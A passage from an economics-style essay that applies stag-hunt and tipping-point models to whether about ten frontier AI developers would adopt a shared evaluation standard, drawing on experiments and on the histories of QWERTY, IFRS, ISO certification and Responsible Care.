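In the running example this is (2 − 3)/3, or minus one third. To raise it to 83 per cent with the other payoffs unchanged, joint adoption would have to be worth about 8.5 to each company instead of 5. A company would then want to adopt once about 35 per cent of the others had.

*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) extends the guarantee to networks that change over time, to one-way links (a small developer may watch a large one that ignores it) and to several competing innovations. Its limit is looser in most cases, and it too does not hold if the innovation's advantage is small compared with the benefit of matching others, or if there is too little noise.

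Either guarantee covers a majority only if a company is more likely to adopt when nobody else has than to leave when everybody has adopted. If errors that lose more payoff are rarer, the running example does not meet this condition at any noise level, because a company loses 3 by adopting alone and only 2 by leaving full adoption. More noise would move some companies to the shared standard, but neither theorem would guarantee that half of them ever use it at the same time.

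In a star network, everyone deals only with a single player at the centre. Arieli and colleagues found that a large star reaches high adoption quickly, even if the innovation isn't risk-dominant, as long as players are more likely to adopt when more of their neighbours have. Suppose a player adopts 10 per cent of the time when none of its neighbours has adopted and 90 per cent of the time when all have. By their formula, half of a large star adopts within about 24 periods on average. The centre adopts by mistake, the others follow it, and by the time it reconsiders, most of its neighbours are adopters. But the centre can lead the others to abandon the innovation just as easily, so adoption doesn't last. On large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, by contrast, adoption that spreads under the conditions of their theorem lasts for a time that grows exponentially with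 the population. Small networks don't keep a high level of adoption for long, because a handful of players can undo it.

It is hard to say which network describes frontier developers. They can all see published evaluation reports, which suggests a fully connected group. Shared customers would tie some pairs more closely than others, and if most developers followed one company, the network would look more like a star. For ten companies with the payoffs of the running example, a quick move to the shared standard is unlikely if the group is fully connected or if some pairs have closer ties. In a star, the move could be quick but might not last.

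### One incident that moves everybody

All of these waits are for companies that err independently. Suppose instead that each period has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident, such as a model causing damage that better tests would have prevented, and that each of the ten companies responds by adopting the shared standard with probability 0.7. After an incident, the chance that at least seven adopt it is 0.65. The probability of a switch is then 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013 per period, so the wait falls from 110,000 periods to about 77.

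This breaks the assumption that errors are independent across companies, because although each company still makes its own decision, they all face the same incident at the same time. Binmore and Samuelson note that shocks common to all players would be interesting to study, but leave them out of their model. For AI developers, these shocks seem too important to omit, since the companies read the same news and answer to some of the same governments.

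The estimate depends heavily on how strongly companies respond to an incident. If each adopts the standard with probability 0.5, the chance that at least seven do is 0.17, and the wait rises to about 290 periods. With probability 0.3, it rises to about 4,700. A modeller would therefore do better to study how many companies changed their practices after past incidents than to refine the rate of everyday errors, which barely affects the wait as long as incidents stay as frequent. Which convention survives then depends on which shocks occur, and can no longer be found by counting independent errors.

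Shocks can also undo adoption. An incident might discredit the shared standard, for instance if a model that passed all its tests went on to cause serious harm, or if an evaluator leaked a company's secrets. Suppose that such an incident also has a 2 per cent chance per period, and that each company responds by going back to its own tests with probability 0.7. Only four have to leave to undo adoption, and at least four leave 99 per cent of the time. With everyday errors at 10 per cent, adoption after a favourable incident would then last about 31 periods on average, down from 78. With quarterly reviews, that is a little under eight years. The companies would spend more than a quarter of their time using the shared standard, compared with less than a thousandth of it without shocks.

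## Counting the early adopters needed to bring in the rest

Ten companies that err independently 10 per cent of the time take about 110,000 periods to reach the shared standard, because seven of them have to adopt it by mistake in the same period. The wait is much shorter if a few companies adopt it on purpose and keep it. The number needed depends on whether the aim is to bring in the others straight away or only to make adoption more common in the long run.

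### Tipping points and long-run predictions

A tipping point is the number of adopters beyond which the rest follow without further errors, which is seven in the running example. Stochastic stability depends on which convention takes more errors to leave. The same payoffs determine both, but a group can pass the tipping point and adopt a standard that isn't stochastically stable. The ten companies would then keep the shared standard for about 78 periods on average before losing it.

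*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "tipping point" to Grodzins's 1957 research on racial segregation in American neighbourhoods. In the 1970s Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter turned the idea into general models. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains how they differed. Schelling drew people's preferences as a smooth curve and looked for the levels of participation, possibly several, at which a group could settle. Granovetter was interested in riots and revolutions, so he asked where a group ends up if it starts with nobody taking part.

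Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person acts alone, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act and nobody would follow. The average threshold is almost the same in both crowds, so an observer who knew only that average couldn't predict what either crowd would do.

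In the running example, every company has a threshold of six others, so no chain of adoption can start on its own. Varying the thresholds while keeping their average at six would not produce a complete chain either. For all ten companies to join one after another, the first must need no others, the second at most one, the third at most two, and so on, so the average threshold can be at most 4.5 out of nine. If the average is higher, something else has to bring in the first adopters.

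### Three committed adopters, or four

Suppose some of the ten companies are committed adopters, which keep the shared standard whatever the others do. In every period, the rest choose the strategy with the higher average payoff, but err 10 per cent of the time.

| Committed adopters | Errors that start full adoption | Periods until it arises | Errors that end it | Periods until it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
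| 0 | 7 | 110,000 | 4 | 78 |
| 1 | 6 | 16,000 | 4 | 120 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,300 | 4 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 370 | 4 | 370 |
| 4 | 3 | 63 | 4 | 790 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 2,200 |

With three committed adopters, it takes four errors among the other seven companies to complete adoption and four to undo it, so the group spends half its time at each convention. With four committed adopters, completing adoption takes three errors and undoing it still takes four. Adoption is therefore stochastically stable, and the group spends about 93 per cent of its time there. Undoing adoption always takes four errors, but four such errors become less likely as the number of committed adopters rises, because fewer companies are left that could make them.

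Four committed adopters are three short of the tipping point. The others don't follow until three more companies adopt by mistake, which takes almost 16 years on average if companies review their tests every quarter. If companies err only 1 per cent of the time, it takes about 51,000 review periods. Seven committed adopters would bring in the remaining three at the next review.

In a large group, the committed share has to exceed the adoption threshold to bring in everyone else at once, but it only has to exceed one less than twice the threshold to make adoption stochastically stable. At a threshold of 0.6, these shares are 60 and 20 per cent. For 100 companies, small-group effects raise the numbers to 61 and 22. But with 22 committed companies and an error rate of 10 per cent, the other 78 would take about two billion billion periods to adopt, so the lower number is of little practical use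 in a large industry.

The number of early adopters needed among ten companies also depends on how the companies compare payoffs. If they revise one at a time and work out what they would earn after switching, six adopters are enough to attract a seventh. With three committed adopters, it then takes only three errors to bring in the rest and four to end adoption, so the shared standard is stochastically stable. Three companies are reportedly planning a joint standards body. Even if all three were fully committed, whether they would be enough could depend on this detail of how the other seven calculate payoffs.

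### Staying matters more than going first

If four companies adopt the standard together but aren't committed to it, each earns 1.7 while the others earn 3. All four go back to their own tests at the next review, and the group again needs seven errors. Four committed companies accept the loss of 1.3 per period for as long as the others stay out, so any company that later adopts the standard by error adds to their number. The published clauses let a developer relax its safeguards if its rivals have none. If they applied to testing, the developer would be an ordinary player of the stag hunt rather than a committed adopter.

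If one of the four committed companies gives up its commitment while the six uncommitted companies are still using their own tests, the expected wait for adoption rises from 63 periods to 370. If it gives it up after everyone has adopted, it keeps using the standard, because an uncommitted company also prefers the standard when nine others use it. But seven companies could then leave by mistake instead of six, so the expected time until collapse falls from 790 periods to 370.

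The effect is larger if the company leaves permanently. The remaining nine keep the standard at first, since each earns 4.4 from it, but three errors among the six uncommitted companies are now enough to end it, which takes about 63 periods. Restoring adoption among the nine would take four errors and about 790 periods. One founder's permanent departure therefore exactly reverses the advantage that four committed adopters had given the standard.

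### Large companies and small ones

Counting companies works only if they are equally important to one another. Suppose that three of the ten are large, and that customers compare any company with a large rival four times as often as with a small one. If the three large companies adopt, two thirds of a small company's dealings are with adopters, and it gains by joining because it would earn 3.3. The three large companies can therefore bring in the seven small ones without errors.

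Until the small companies join, though, each large company has only 8/15 of its dealings with adopters and earns 2.7, less than it would earn using its own tests. If all ten companies review their choices at the same time, the large ones need to keep the shared standard for just one period despite the lower earnings. If they don't, they drop it as the small companies adopt it, and the small companies drop it soon afterwards.

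Seven committed small companies couldn't bring in the three large ones, because a large company would have 7/15 of its dealings with them and would earn only 2.3 by joining. The number of early adopters needed therefore depends on which companies they are, and three can be enough even where seven others are too few.

### A split that lasts

Companies can also differ in their attitudes to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* studies a group whose members have the same payoffs but one of two attitudes to risk. In its main example, an adopter gets 4 against another adopter and 0 against a non-adopter, while a non-adopter gets 3 against an adopter and 2 against another non-adopter. Of 100 players, 30 like risk so much that they adopt once about 2 per cent of the group has. The other 70 dislike risk and wait until about 88 per cent have adopted. When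 the 30 have adopted and the 70 have not, no player wants to switch.

This split is also very hard to undo. Three errors can move the group from no adoption to the split, but moving back takes 28. Moving from full adoption to the split takes 13 errors, and moving back takes 58. As errors become rare, the group therefore spends nearly all its time split, with an average payoff of 1.97, which is less than the 2 everyone would get if nobody adopted and the 4 they would get if everybody did.

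A split is possible only if the share of bold players lies between the lower threshold, a, and the higher threshold, b. For the split to be the only stochastically stable outcome in a large group, the share must be more than 2a and less than 2b − 1. A share can meet both of these limits only if the thresholds are more than one half apart. According to the paper, an earlier model by Neary, in which two groups disagree about which convention is better, gives the same limits.

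With the payoffs of the running example, the same method gives a lasting split if four to six of the ten companies value an even chance of 5 or nothing at 4.3 and the rest value it at 1.2. In a split with five of each kind, the adopters would earn 2.2 each and the others 3. Companies in the same business seem unlikely to differ this much in their attitudes to risk.

In the paper's model, a planner can prevent the split by making some players more willing to take risks. With 100 risk-neutral players who have a threshold of two thirds, making 34 of them very bold is enough for full adoption to prevail. Adding new bold players to the original 100 instead takes at least 51. Making fewer than 34 of the original players bold isn't enough, however bold they become. In a large group, a bold share between about 4 and 33 per cent produces the split, which leaves players worse off on average than if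 the planner had done nothing.

The minimum share of one third equals twice the original threshold minus one. The formula is the same as for committed adopters because a player who likes risk enough will adopt even when almost no one else has. The proposal is aimed mainly at autonomous agents, whose designers can set their attitude to risk, rather than at companies. The paper gives no estimate of how long any of these changes would take.

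### How large groups fall to the safe choice

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments in which students played something close to a stag hunt with the whole group at once. Crawford (1991) describes the set-up in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

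In groups of 14 to 16, efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had dropped to the lowest level. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent chose the highest level immediately and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the game. When effort cost money again, 84 per cent were at the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had just coordinated on the best outcome.

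With the same payoffs, 90 per cent of students in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while there was no clear trend in pairs that changed every round. Crawford suggests that students in fixed pairs chose partly to influence their partner's later choices, which they had little reason to attempt elsewhere.

Group size matters so much here because one low effort spoils the result for everyone. If the shared standard were worth 5 to adopters only when all ten companies used it, each company would have to be about 94 per cent sure of each of its nine rivals to prefer adopting over a guaranteed 3. With a single rival, 60 per cent would be enough. In the running example the benefit grows with each adopter, so one company's refusal does much less damage. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which pay depended on the median effort in a group of nine. Nearly all of these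 groups settled at the median of their first round, high or low. Early choices might likewise be decisive if a regulator accepted the tests once most developers used them, while a regulator that waited for every developer would risk the kind of collapse seen in the larger groups.

### One extra person in a group of strangers

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority can change an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to keep using a different one.

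In five groups, the committed minority made up at most 21 per cent. All five groups kept the old name, and by the last round only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants, on average, were using the new one. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the ordinary participants switched in all five. In one of the five comparisons, the successful minority had one more member than the unsuccessful one.

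Both names were equally good, so a person who knew what everyone was doing would have switched only after more than half the group had. A quarter was enough because people judged by their own recent encounters, as in Young's model of conventions. Centola and colleagues could predict 80 per cent of choices by assuming that people remembered about their last twelve encounters. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, a person has a 1.4 per cent chance of having met it in at least seven of twelve encounters. If only 15 per cent are committed, the chance is 0.07 per cent. Each person who switches makes the others more likely to meet the new name.

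In Centola and colleagues' model, the tipping point in a large group is about 24 per cent when players remember twelve encounters. Players with the running example's threshold of 0.6 would need to have met at least eight adopters in those twelve encounters, which raises the tipping point to about 38 per cent. Companies that can read all their rivals' reports don't depend on which rivals they happen to meet, so for them the figure stays at roughly 60 per cent. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal value.

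### When everyone wants to change and nobody does

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,020 students played in 54 groups, mostly of 20, and no one was instructed to stay committed. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Students then came to earn more from green one by one, until all of them would have been better off if the group had switched. Students whose choices didn't match their partner's paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group chose the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

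The tipping threshold in this game is one half, minus half the ratio of the benefit of the preferred colour to the maximum penalty. A benefit worth 40 per cent of the penalty, for example, gives a threshold of 30 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would switch if the threshold was below about 35 per cent and would otherwise get stuck. They varied the threshold in some treatments and kept it at 43 per cent in others while changing what students knew or could earn:

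| Treatment | Groups that switched, out of six |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 43 per cent | 0 |
| Threshold of 30 per cent (larger benefit) | 6 |
| Threshold of 23 per cent (smaller penalty) | 5 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 1 |
| 43 per cent, with a poll of preferences | 5 |
| 43 per cent, with public information about preferences | 4 |
| 43 per cent, in a smaller group | 3 |
| 43 per cent, with rewards for the earliest switchers | 3 |
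| 43 per cent, with faster news of others' choices | 1 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four treatments. When students set the penalty, they made it too high, apparently to avoid the cost of a transition, and the threshold averaged 40 per cent. In the basic treatment with a threshold of 43 per cent, no more than 20 per cent of a group ever chose green at the same time, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary of the version published in 2021. (It counts ten successes among the twelve groups with a poll or public information, one more than the working paper.)

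Once everyone preferred green, it was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so a student who expected half the others to choose green would have done better by choosing it too. The theory of rare errors therefore predicts that groups will favour green in the long run, but these groups stayed at blue for as long as the experiment lasted. The running example's threshold of 60 per cent is higher than any in the experiment, so a spontaneous switch should be even harder.

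The polls worked without changing any payoffs, which suggests that developers might learn something useful by stating simultaneously whether they would prefer a common standard. In this experiment, faster news of what others were doing discouraged attempts at change, because students mostly learned that nobody else had moved. Those who tried to start a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in groups that switched. A company answerable to investors may find it harder to justify such a sacrifice.

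### Why a quarter isn't a rule

Everall and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found average tipping points of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in experiments and other empirical work, within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. But they counted only cases in which a minority became a majority, so their figures would exclude a standard that needs seven adopters out of ten before the rest follow.

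The percentage of early adopters needed also changes with the payoffs. Suppose that three of the ten developers, more than a quarter, are committed and that the error rate is 10 per cent. If joint adoption is worth 5 to each company, the others take about 370 periods to join. If it is worth 4, they take about 5,700 periods, and the stochastically stable outcome is for them to keep using their own tests. If it is worth 7, two errors are enough to bring the others in, and they join after about seven periods.

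## Checking the model against technology and certification standards

Nobody has measured the payoffs used to calculate the tipping points above, but economists have studied how some common standards spread in other industries. Most of the theory concerns technology, where a keyboard layout or a plug becomes more useful as more people use it. Accounting rules and chemical safety codes are closer to an evaluation standard, and the evidence about them is less encouraging.

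### How a technology gets locked in

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it too. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro developed the theory in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). They showed that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with those of rivals, even when compatibility would make society better off, because it helps the rivals catch up. An AI developer whose own test results are already trusted might resist a common standard for the same reason.

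*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how such a market can settle on one technology by chance. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose this preference is worth 3 and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first people choose the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. Once A leads by four, its larger network outweighs a preference for B, and every newcomer chooses A. The same happens for B if it gets four ahead. Reaching a lead of four takes 16 arrivals on average, and either technology is equally likely to win.

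A market can also lock in a worse technology when everyone has the same tastes. In another of Arthur's examples, the first user would get a benefit of 10 from A or 4 from B, but every ten users add 1 to the benefit of A and 3 to the benefit of B. Everyone chooses A because it is always better at the time. If the first 30 people had chosen B instead, B would have caught up, and later users would have got more from it than they now get from A.

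*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the 1989 article, points out that the result may be inefficient even though every choice is rational, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't always change it. Small early events also don't average out. The 1989 article adds that foresight can make lock-in more likely, since someone who expects A to win has a reason to choose it before its lead reaches four.

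The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned the layout employers' machines had, employers bought machines typists could already use, and retraining cost too much for either side to change alone. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which August Dvorak's rival layout saved enough time to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

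Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's evidence was weak and that Dvorak had probably helped produce it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved less than QWERTY typists who got extra training. If Dvorak's layout is hardly better, QWERTY shows that a standard can last, but not that people can get stuck with a bad one. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's 1983 paper, nevertheless describes QWERTY as neither the most efficient nor the most practical layout.

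Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies to AI evaluations too. Anyone who thinks developers are stuck with separate tests has to show that the benefit of switching to common tests would exceed the cost. The running example assumes this.

### When chance never stops

In Arthur's market, chance no longer matters once a technology is far enough ahead. Kandori and Rob (1998), in *Bandwagon Effects and Long Run Technology Choice*, applied stochastic stability to the same kind of market, but there users keep revising their choices and making errors. With any number of technologies, one that is risk-dominant in a pairwise comparison with every rival prevails in the long run if the bandwagon effect is, roughly, that a new user of a technology benefits its existing users more than anyone else.

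With more than two options, the comparison with one half can fail, but their condition identifies cases where comparing two options at a time is enough. Suppose developers can keep their own tests for a payoff of 3 or choose between two common standards, which are worth 5 and 7 if everyone uses them and nothing to a lone user. If half of the others use the second standard and the rest all use the same alternative, the second standard gives a payoff of 3.5 and neither alternative gives more than 3. A large group therefore spends most of the long run using the second standard, whatever its members used at first.

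Arthur's model makes no such prediction, because early arrivals decide the outcome permanently. The two models differ less over a limited period. A group that needs many simultaneous errors to switch will appear locked in for as long as anyone observes it, and even Kandori, Mailath and Rob, who proved the 1993 theorem, did not expect errors to displace QWERTY. For ten developers over the next decade, Arthur's emphasis on early events seems the better guide, unless an incident makes several companies switch at once.

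### Why willing companies wait

Foresight can also help an industry change standards. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), studied firms that anticipate one another's choices. Suppose the ten developers decide one after another, can't reverse their decisions, and know each other's payoffs. If the first nine have adopted the shared standard, the tenth adopts too, because its payoff is then 5 instead of 3. The ninth knows this, so it adopts if the first eight have. The same reasoning works back to the first developer, which can adopt knowing that all the others will follow, so the standard spreads without any errors.

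The argument fails when companies are unsure what their rivals want. Two companies may both want to share the standard, while each thinks there is an even chance that the other would never adopt it. A company that adopts first gets 5 if the other follows and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 2.5. It gets 3 by keeping its own tests, so it prefers to wait and adopt the standard only if the other goes first. Both wait, although either would have followed the other. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. In their model, the firms most eager for the new standard may adopt it first, and others adopt it only after they see a rival do so.

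Talking solves the problem for firms that want the same thing, much as polls of preferences did in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues. But when their preferences differ, talking can make a switch less likely. A firm that mildly prefers the old standard may follow other firms once they have switched, but if it can announce its opposition beforehand, they may never switch.

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) adds users who arrive over time. The first users of a new technology go without a large network while it grows, and later users benefit from their early adoption, so a better technology may never get started. Newcomers can also rush to a new technology and leave users of the old one stranded. A supplier can affect the outcome by announcing a product before it is ready. Similarly, a credible announcement that common AI tests will arrive next year might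 lead a developer not to invest in its own tests this year.

### A standards war that didn't tip

In 1997 manufacturers sold two incompatible versions of the 56K modem, which carried data over telephone lines at up to 56 kilobits per second. US Robotics had developed one version, and Rockwell and Lucent had developed the other. Internet providers needed equipment that matched their customers' modems, and people in the industry expected the market to settle on a single version.

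Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman found instead, in *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (2006), that providers were less likely to adopt a version if more of their competitors had adopted it. This suggests they wanted to stand out from nearby rivals, which may have kept the market divided until the International Telecommunication Union agreed on a common standard in 1998. *Coordination costs and standard setting*, which examines the negotiations, argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading in this case.

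The stag hunt can't produce this pattern, because adopting always becomes more attractive as others adopt. Suppose instead that a company earns 5 if everyone adopts and 3 if nobody does, but 4 if it adopts alone and 6 if it alone stays out. Adopting then earns more only if at most four of the nine others have adopted, so ten companies settle at five adopters and five non-adopters. AI developers might also want to stand out, for example by advertising tests stricter than the standard or by releasing models sooner. If that motive is strong enough, the market will stay divided however many companies adopt first.

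### Accounting rules that small countries couldn't ignore

Between 2003 and 2008, more than 50 countries required all listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Accounting rules usually develop alongside a country's courts, auditors and securities laws, yet few of these countries had substantially changed how they enforced the rules. *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS* (Ramanna and Sletten, 2013) tested whether a network effect could explain this rapid adoption. Common rules make it easier for foreign investors and trading partners to read a company's accounts, so a country should gain more from IFRS when more of its partners use them.

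The researchers classified 92 jurisdictions each year as having no IFRS activity, partial adoption or full adoption. They measured a country's network by its trade with full adopters, relative to the size of its economy. Because adoption can change trade, they used trade figures from three years earlier. They also controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, pressure from the World Bank and the arrival of large audit firms, among other things.

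Countries with stronger networks moved further towards IFRS, and the effect was much larger in small countries. The difference between the lower and upper quartiles of network strength accounted for 46 per cent of the step from no activity to partial adoption among the smallest quarter of countries, but only 5 per cent among the largest quarter. The head of Ghana's accountancy body said in 2006 that Ghana "had no choice but to wake up and join the bandwagon". China obtained exceptions before bringing its rules closer to IFRS, and the United States put off a decision indefinitely in 2012.

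The running example can reproduce this difference if a large developer gets more from its own tests because customers already trust it. A company that values its own tests at 4 needs eight of the nine others to adopt the standard before it does, compared with only four if it values them at 2. An evaluation standard might therefore spread quickly among smaller developers but stop before reaching the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

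The spread of IFRS also began with an unusually large adopter. The members of the European Union and the European Economic Area decided jointly in 2002 to adopt IFRS by 2005, and trade with them was an especially important source of the network effect. Their decision looks more like a joint move by a coalition than a series of independent errors.

Ramanna and Sletten's evidence covers trade but not investment, for which they lacked data. It also concerns the benefits countries expected, and does not show whether they received them. A country can require IFRS without having the auditors and courts to make companies follow them, so a count of adoptions would not show which countries can enforce the standards.

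### Certificates that customers ask for

ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, and ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart, rely on outside auditors. In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson studied ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They found that pressure to adopt came mainly from governments and foreign multinationals, and that certification also spread between trading partners.

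Pressure from a customer differs from a network effect among adopters. If a manufacturer requires a certificate from its suppliers, a supplier gains from having one even if no competitor does. In the running example, this raises *b*, the payoff to a lone adopter. If *b* rises above 3, the game is no longer a stag hunt. The spread would still look like a bandwagon to an outsider, because many suppliers would adopt at about the same time.

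Widespread certification doesn't guarantee better conduct. A draft review of research on ISO 14001 by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describes mixed results. One study found that certificates mainly gave outsiders information about a company's efforts to improve its management system, and weren't linked to lower emissions. But the two most systematic comparisons over time found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones.

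### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry started in October 1989, is probably the closest parallel to a safety standard that competitors run themselves. The 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and hurt the whole industry's reputation. According to industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The industry's trade association required its members to take part in the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress.

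King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members' plants polluted more than comparable ones to begin with, and they improved more slowly relative to their sectors than non-members' plants. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms or plants, so there is better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

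The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990, improvement sped up mainly among non-members, possibly because the programme drew outsiders' attention to them.

King and Lenox suggest that membership could serve as a smoke screen. Joining gave a company some protection from critics and lawsuits, which left it with less reason to make an effort. The association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes, and competition law limits how far a group of rivals can punish one of its members. However, emissions are only one part of safety, and the programme may have helped in ways this study could not measure.

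The programme didn't tip the industry either. King and Lenox counted 130 members among chemical producers in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large firms and had about a third of all plants, but well over a thousand other firms stayed out. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of an association without joining it. A better reputation for the whole industry, like a lower risk of accidents, therefore gives no firm a reason to join.

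Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for firms choosing whether to join the programme. In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues count this study, like King and Lenox's, as evidence that the programme led to worse environmental outcomes.

From 2005 the association required audits by independent firms, which should have addressed one of the programme's main weaknesses. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One likely reason is that the auditors certified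 management systems without requiring any particular level of performance. An AI auditor who confirmed that a developer had an evaluation process, but not that it had run the tests properly or acted on the results, could have just as little effect.

American nuclear power companies did better, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations appears to have greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation gave those members less reason to compete. The institute could also pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes depend on clear and impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

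### Which features carry over

| | Technology standard | Evaluation standard | Effect on tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from others' adoption | Equipment works with more users | Comparable results, wider acceptance | Similar for comparability; acceptance may come all at once |
| Compliance | Usually obvious in use | Visible only to an informed outsider | Claims can spread without the tests |
| Number of adopters | Often thousands or millions | About ten, of unequal importance | A few companies can start or block adoption |
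| Foresight | Most users react; suppliers plan | Companies plan and can negotiate | Adoption can spread without errors, or stall although all are willing |
| Cost of switching | Paid mostly once | Partly paid again with every model | Adoption is easier to reverse |
| Adoption in name only | Difficult | Easy without proper checks | The number of adopters says little about conduct |

The two kinds of standard have the same dynamics because of comparability. The differences in the second and last rows weaken the analogy most. A plug that doesn't fit the socket is useless to its owner, but a company may get the full benefit of an evaluation standard by claiming to follow it without doing the work.

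In the running example, real adoption costs a company 3 in extra tests, delay and disclosure. Suppose a company can announce that it has adopted the standard, do a token amount of testing at a cost of 0.5, and persuade outsiders that it is a real adopter. If just one of the nine others has adopted, the pretender earns about 3.1, slightly more than the 3 it would get from its own tests. The adoption threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so announcements spread easily. But a pretender always earns 2.5 more than a company that runs the tests, which gives real adopters an incentive to become pretenders too. If outsiders find out and stop believing anyone, the benefits disappear and the companies go back to their own tests.

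Fast adoption is therefore weak evidence that a standard is working, and may even be a sign that it is easy to claim to follow it. If an audit had an even chance of exposing a pretender, the penalty would need to be more than 5 to remove the pretender's advantage. In the example, recognition is worth 3 per period once everyone has adopted, so losing it for two periods would be enough.

Switching costs also work differently. A typist who has learned a new layout gains nothing by going back, but a developer that drops the shared tests saves their cost on every later model, so adoption locks it in less. Still, a developer has to pay up front to train staff and contract with evaluators. If any change of policy costs 1, and companies weigh this against one period's earnings, a company waits until eight others have adopted before it joins. But if five adopt by mistake, they keep the standard, because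 each loses less than 0.8 by keeping it and would pay 1 to drop it. The group can therefore stay at five, six or seven adopters, which it could not do without the switching cost.

Technology users can often avoid choosing by keeping two systems. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, show that when keeping both is a small burden and people interact locally, the convention that is better for everyone prevails, even if it isn't risk-dominant. When the burden is large, the risk-dominant convention prevails. If adding the shared tests to its own lowered a developer's payoff by 0.2, one other adopter among its nine rivals would be enough to make running both worthwhile. But an adapter helps a lone user of a new plug because that user's only loss is incompatibility. Running both sets of tests would not spare a lone adopter of the evaluation standard its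 losses, which come from the cost of the tests, the delay and the disclosure. The burden of running both is therefore small only where the two sets largely overlap.

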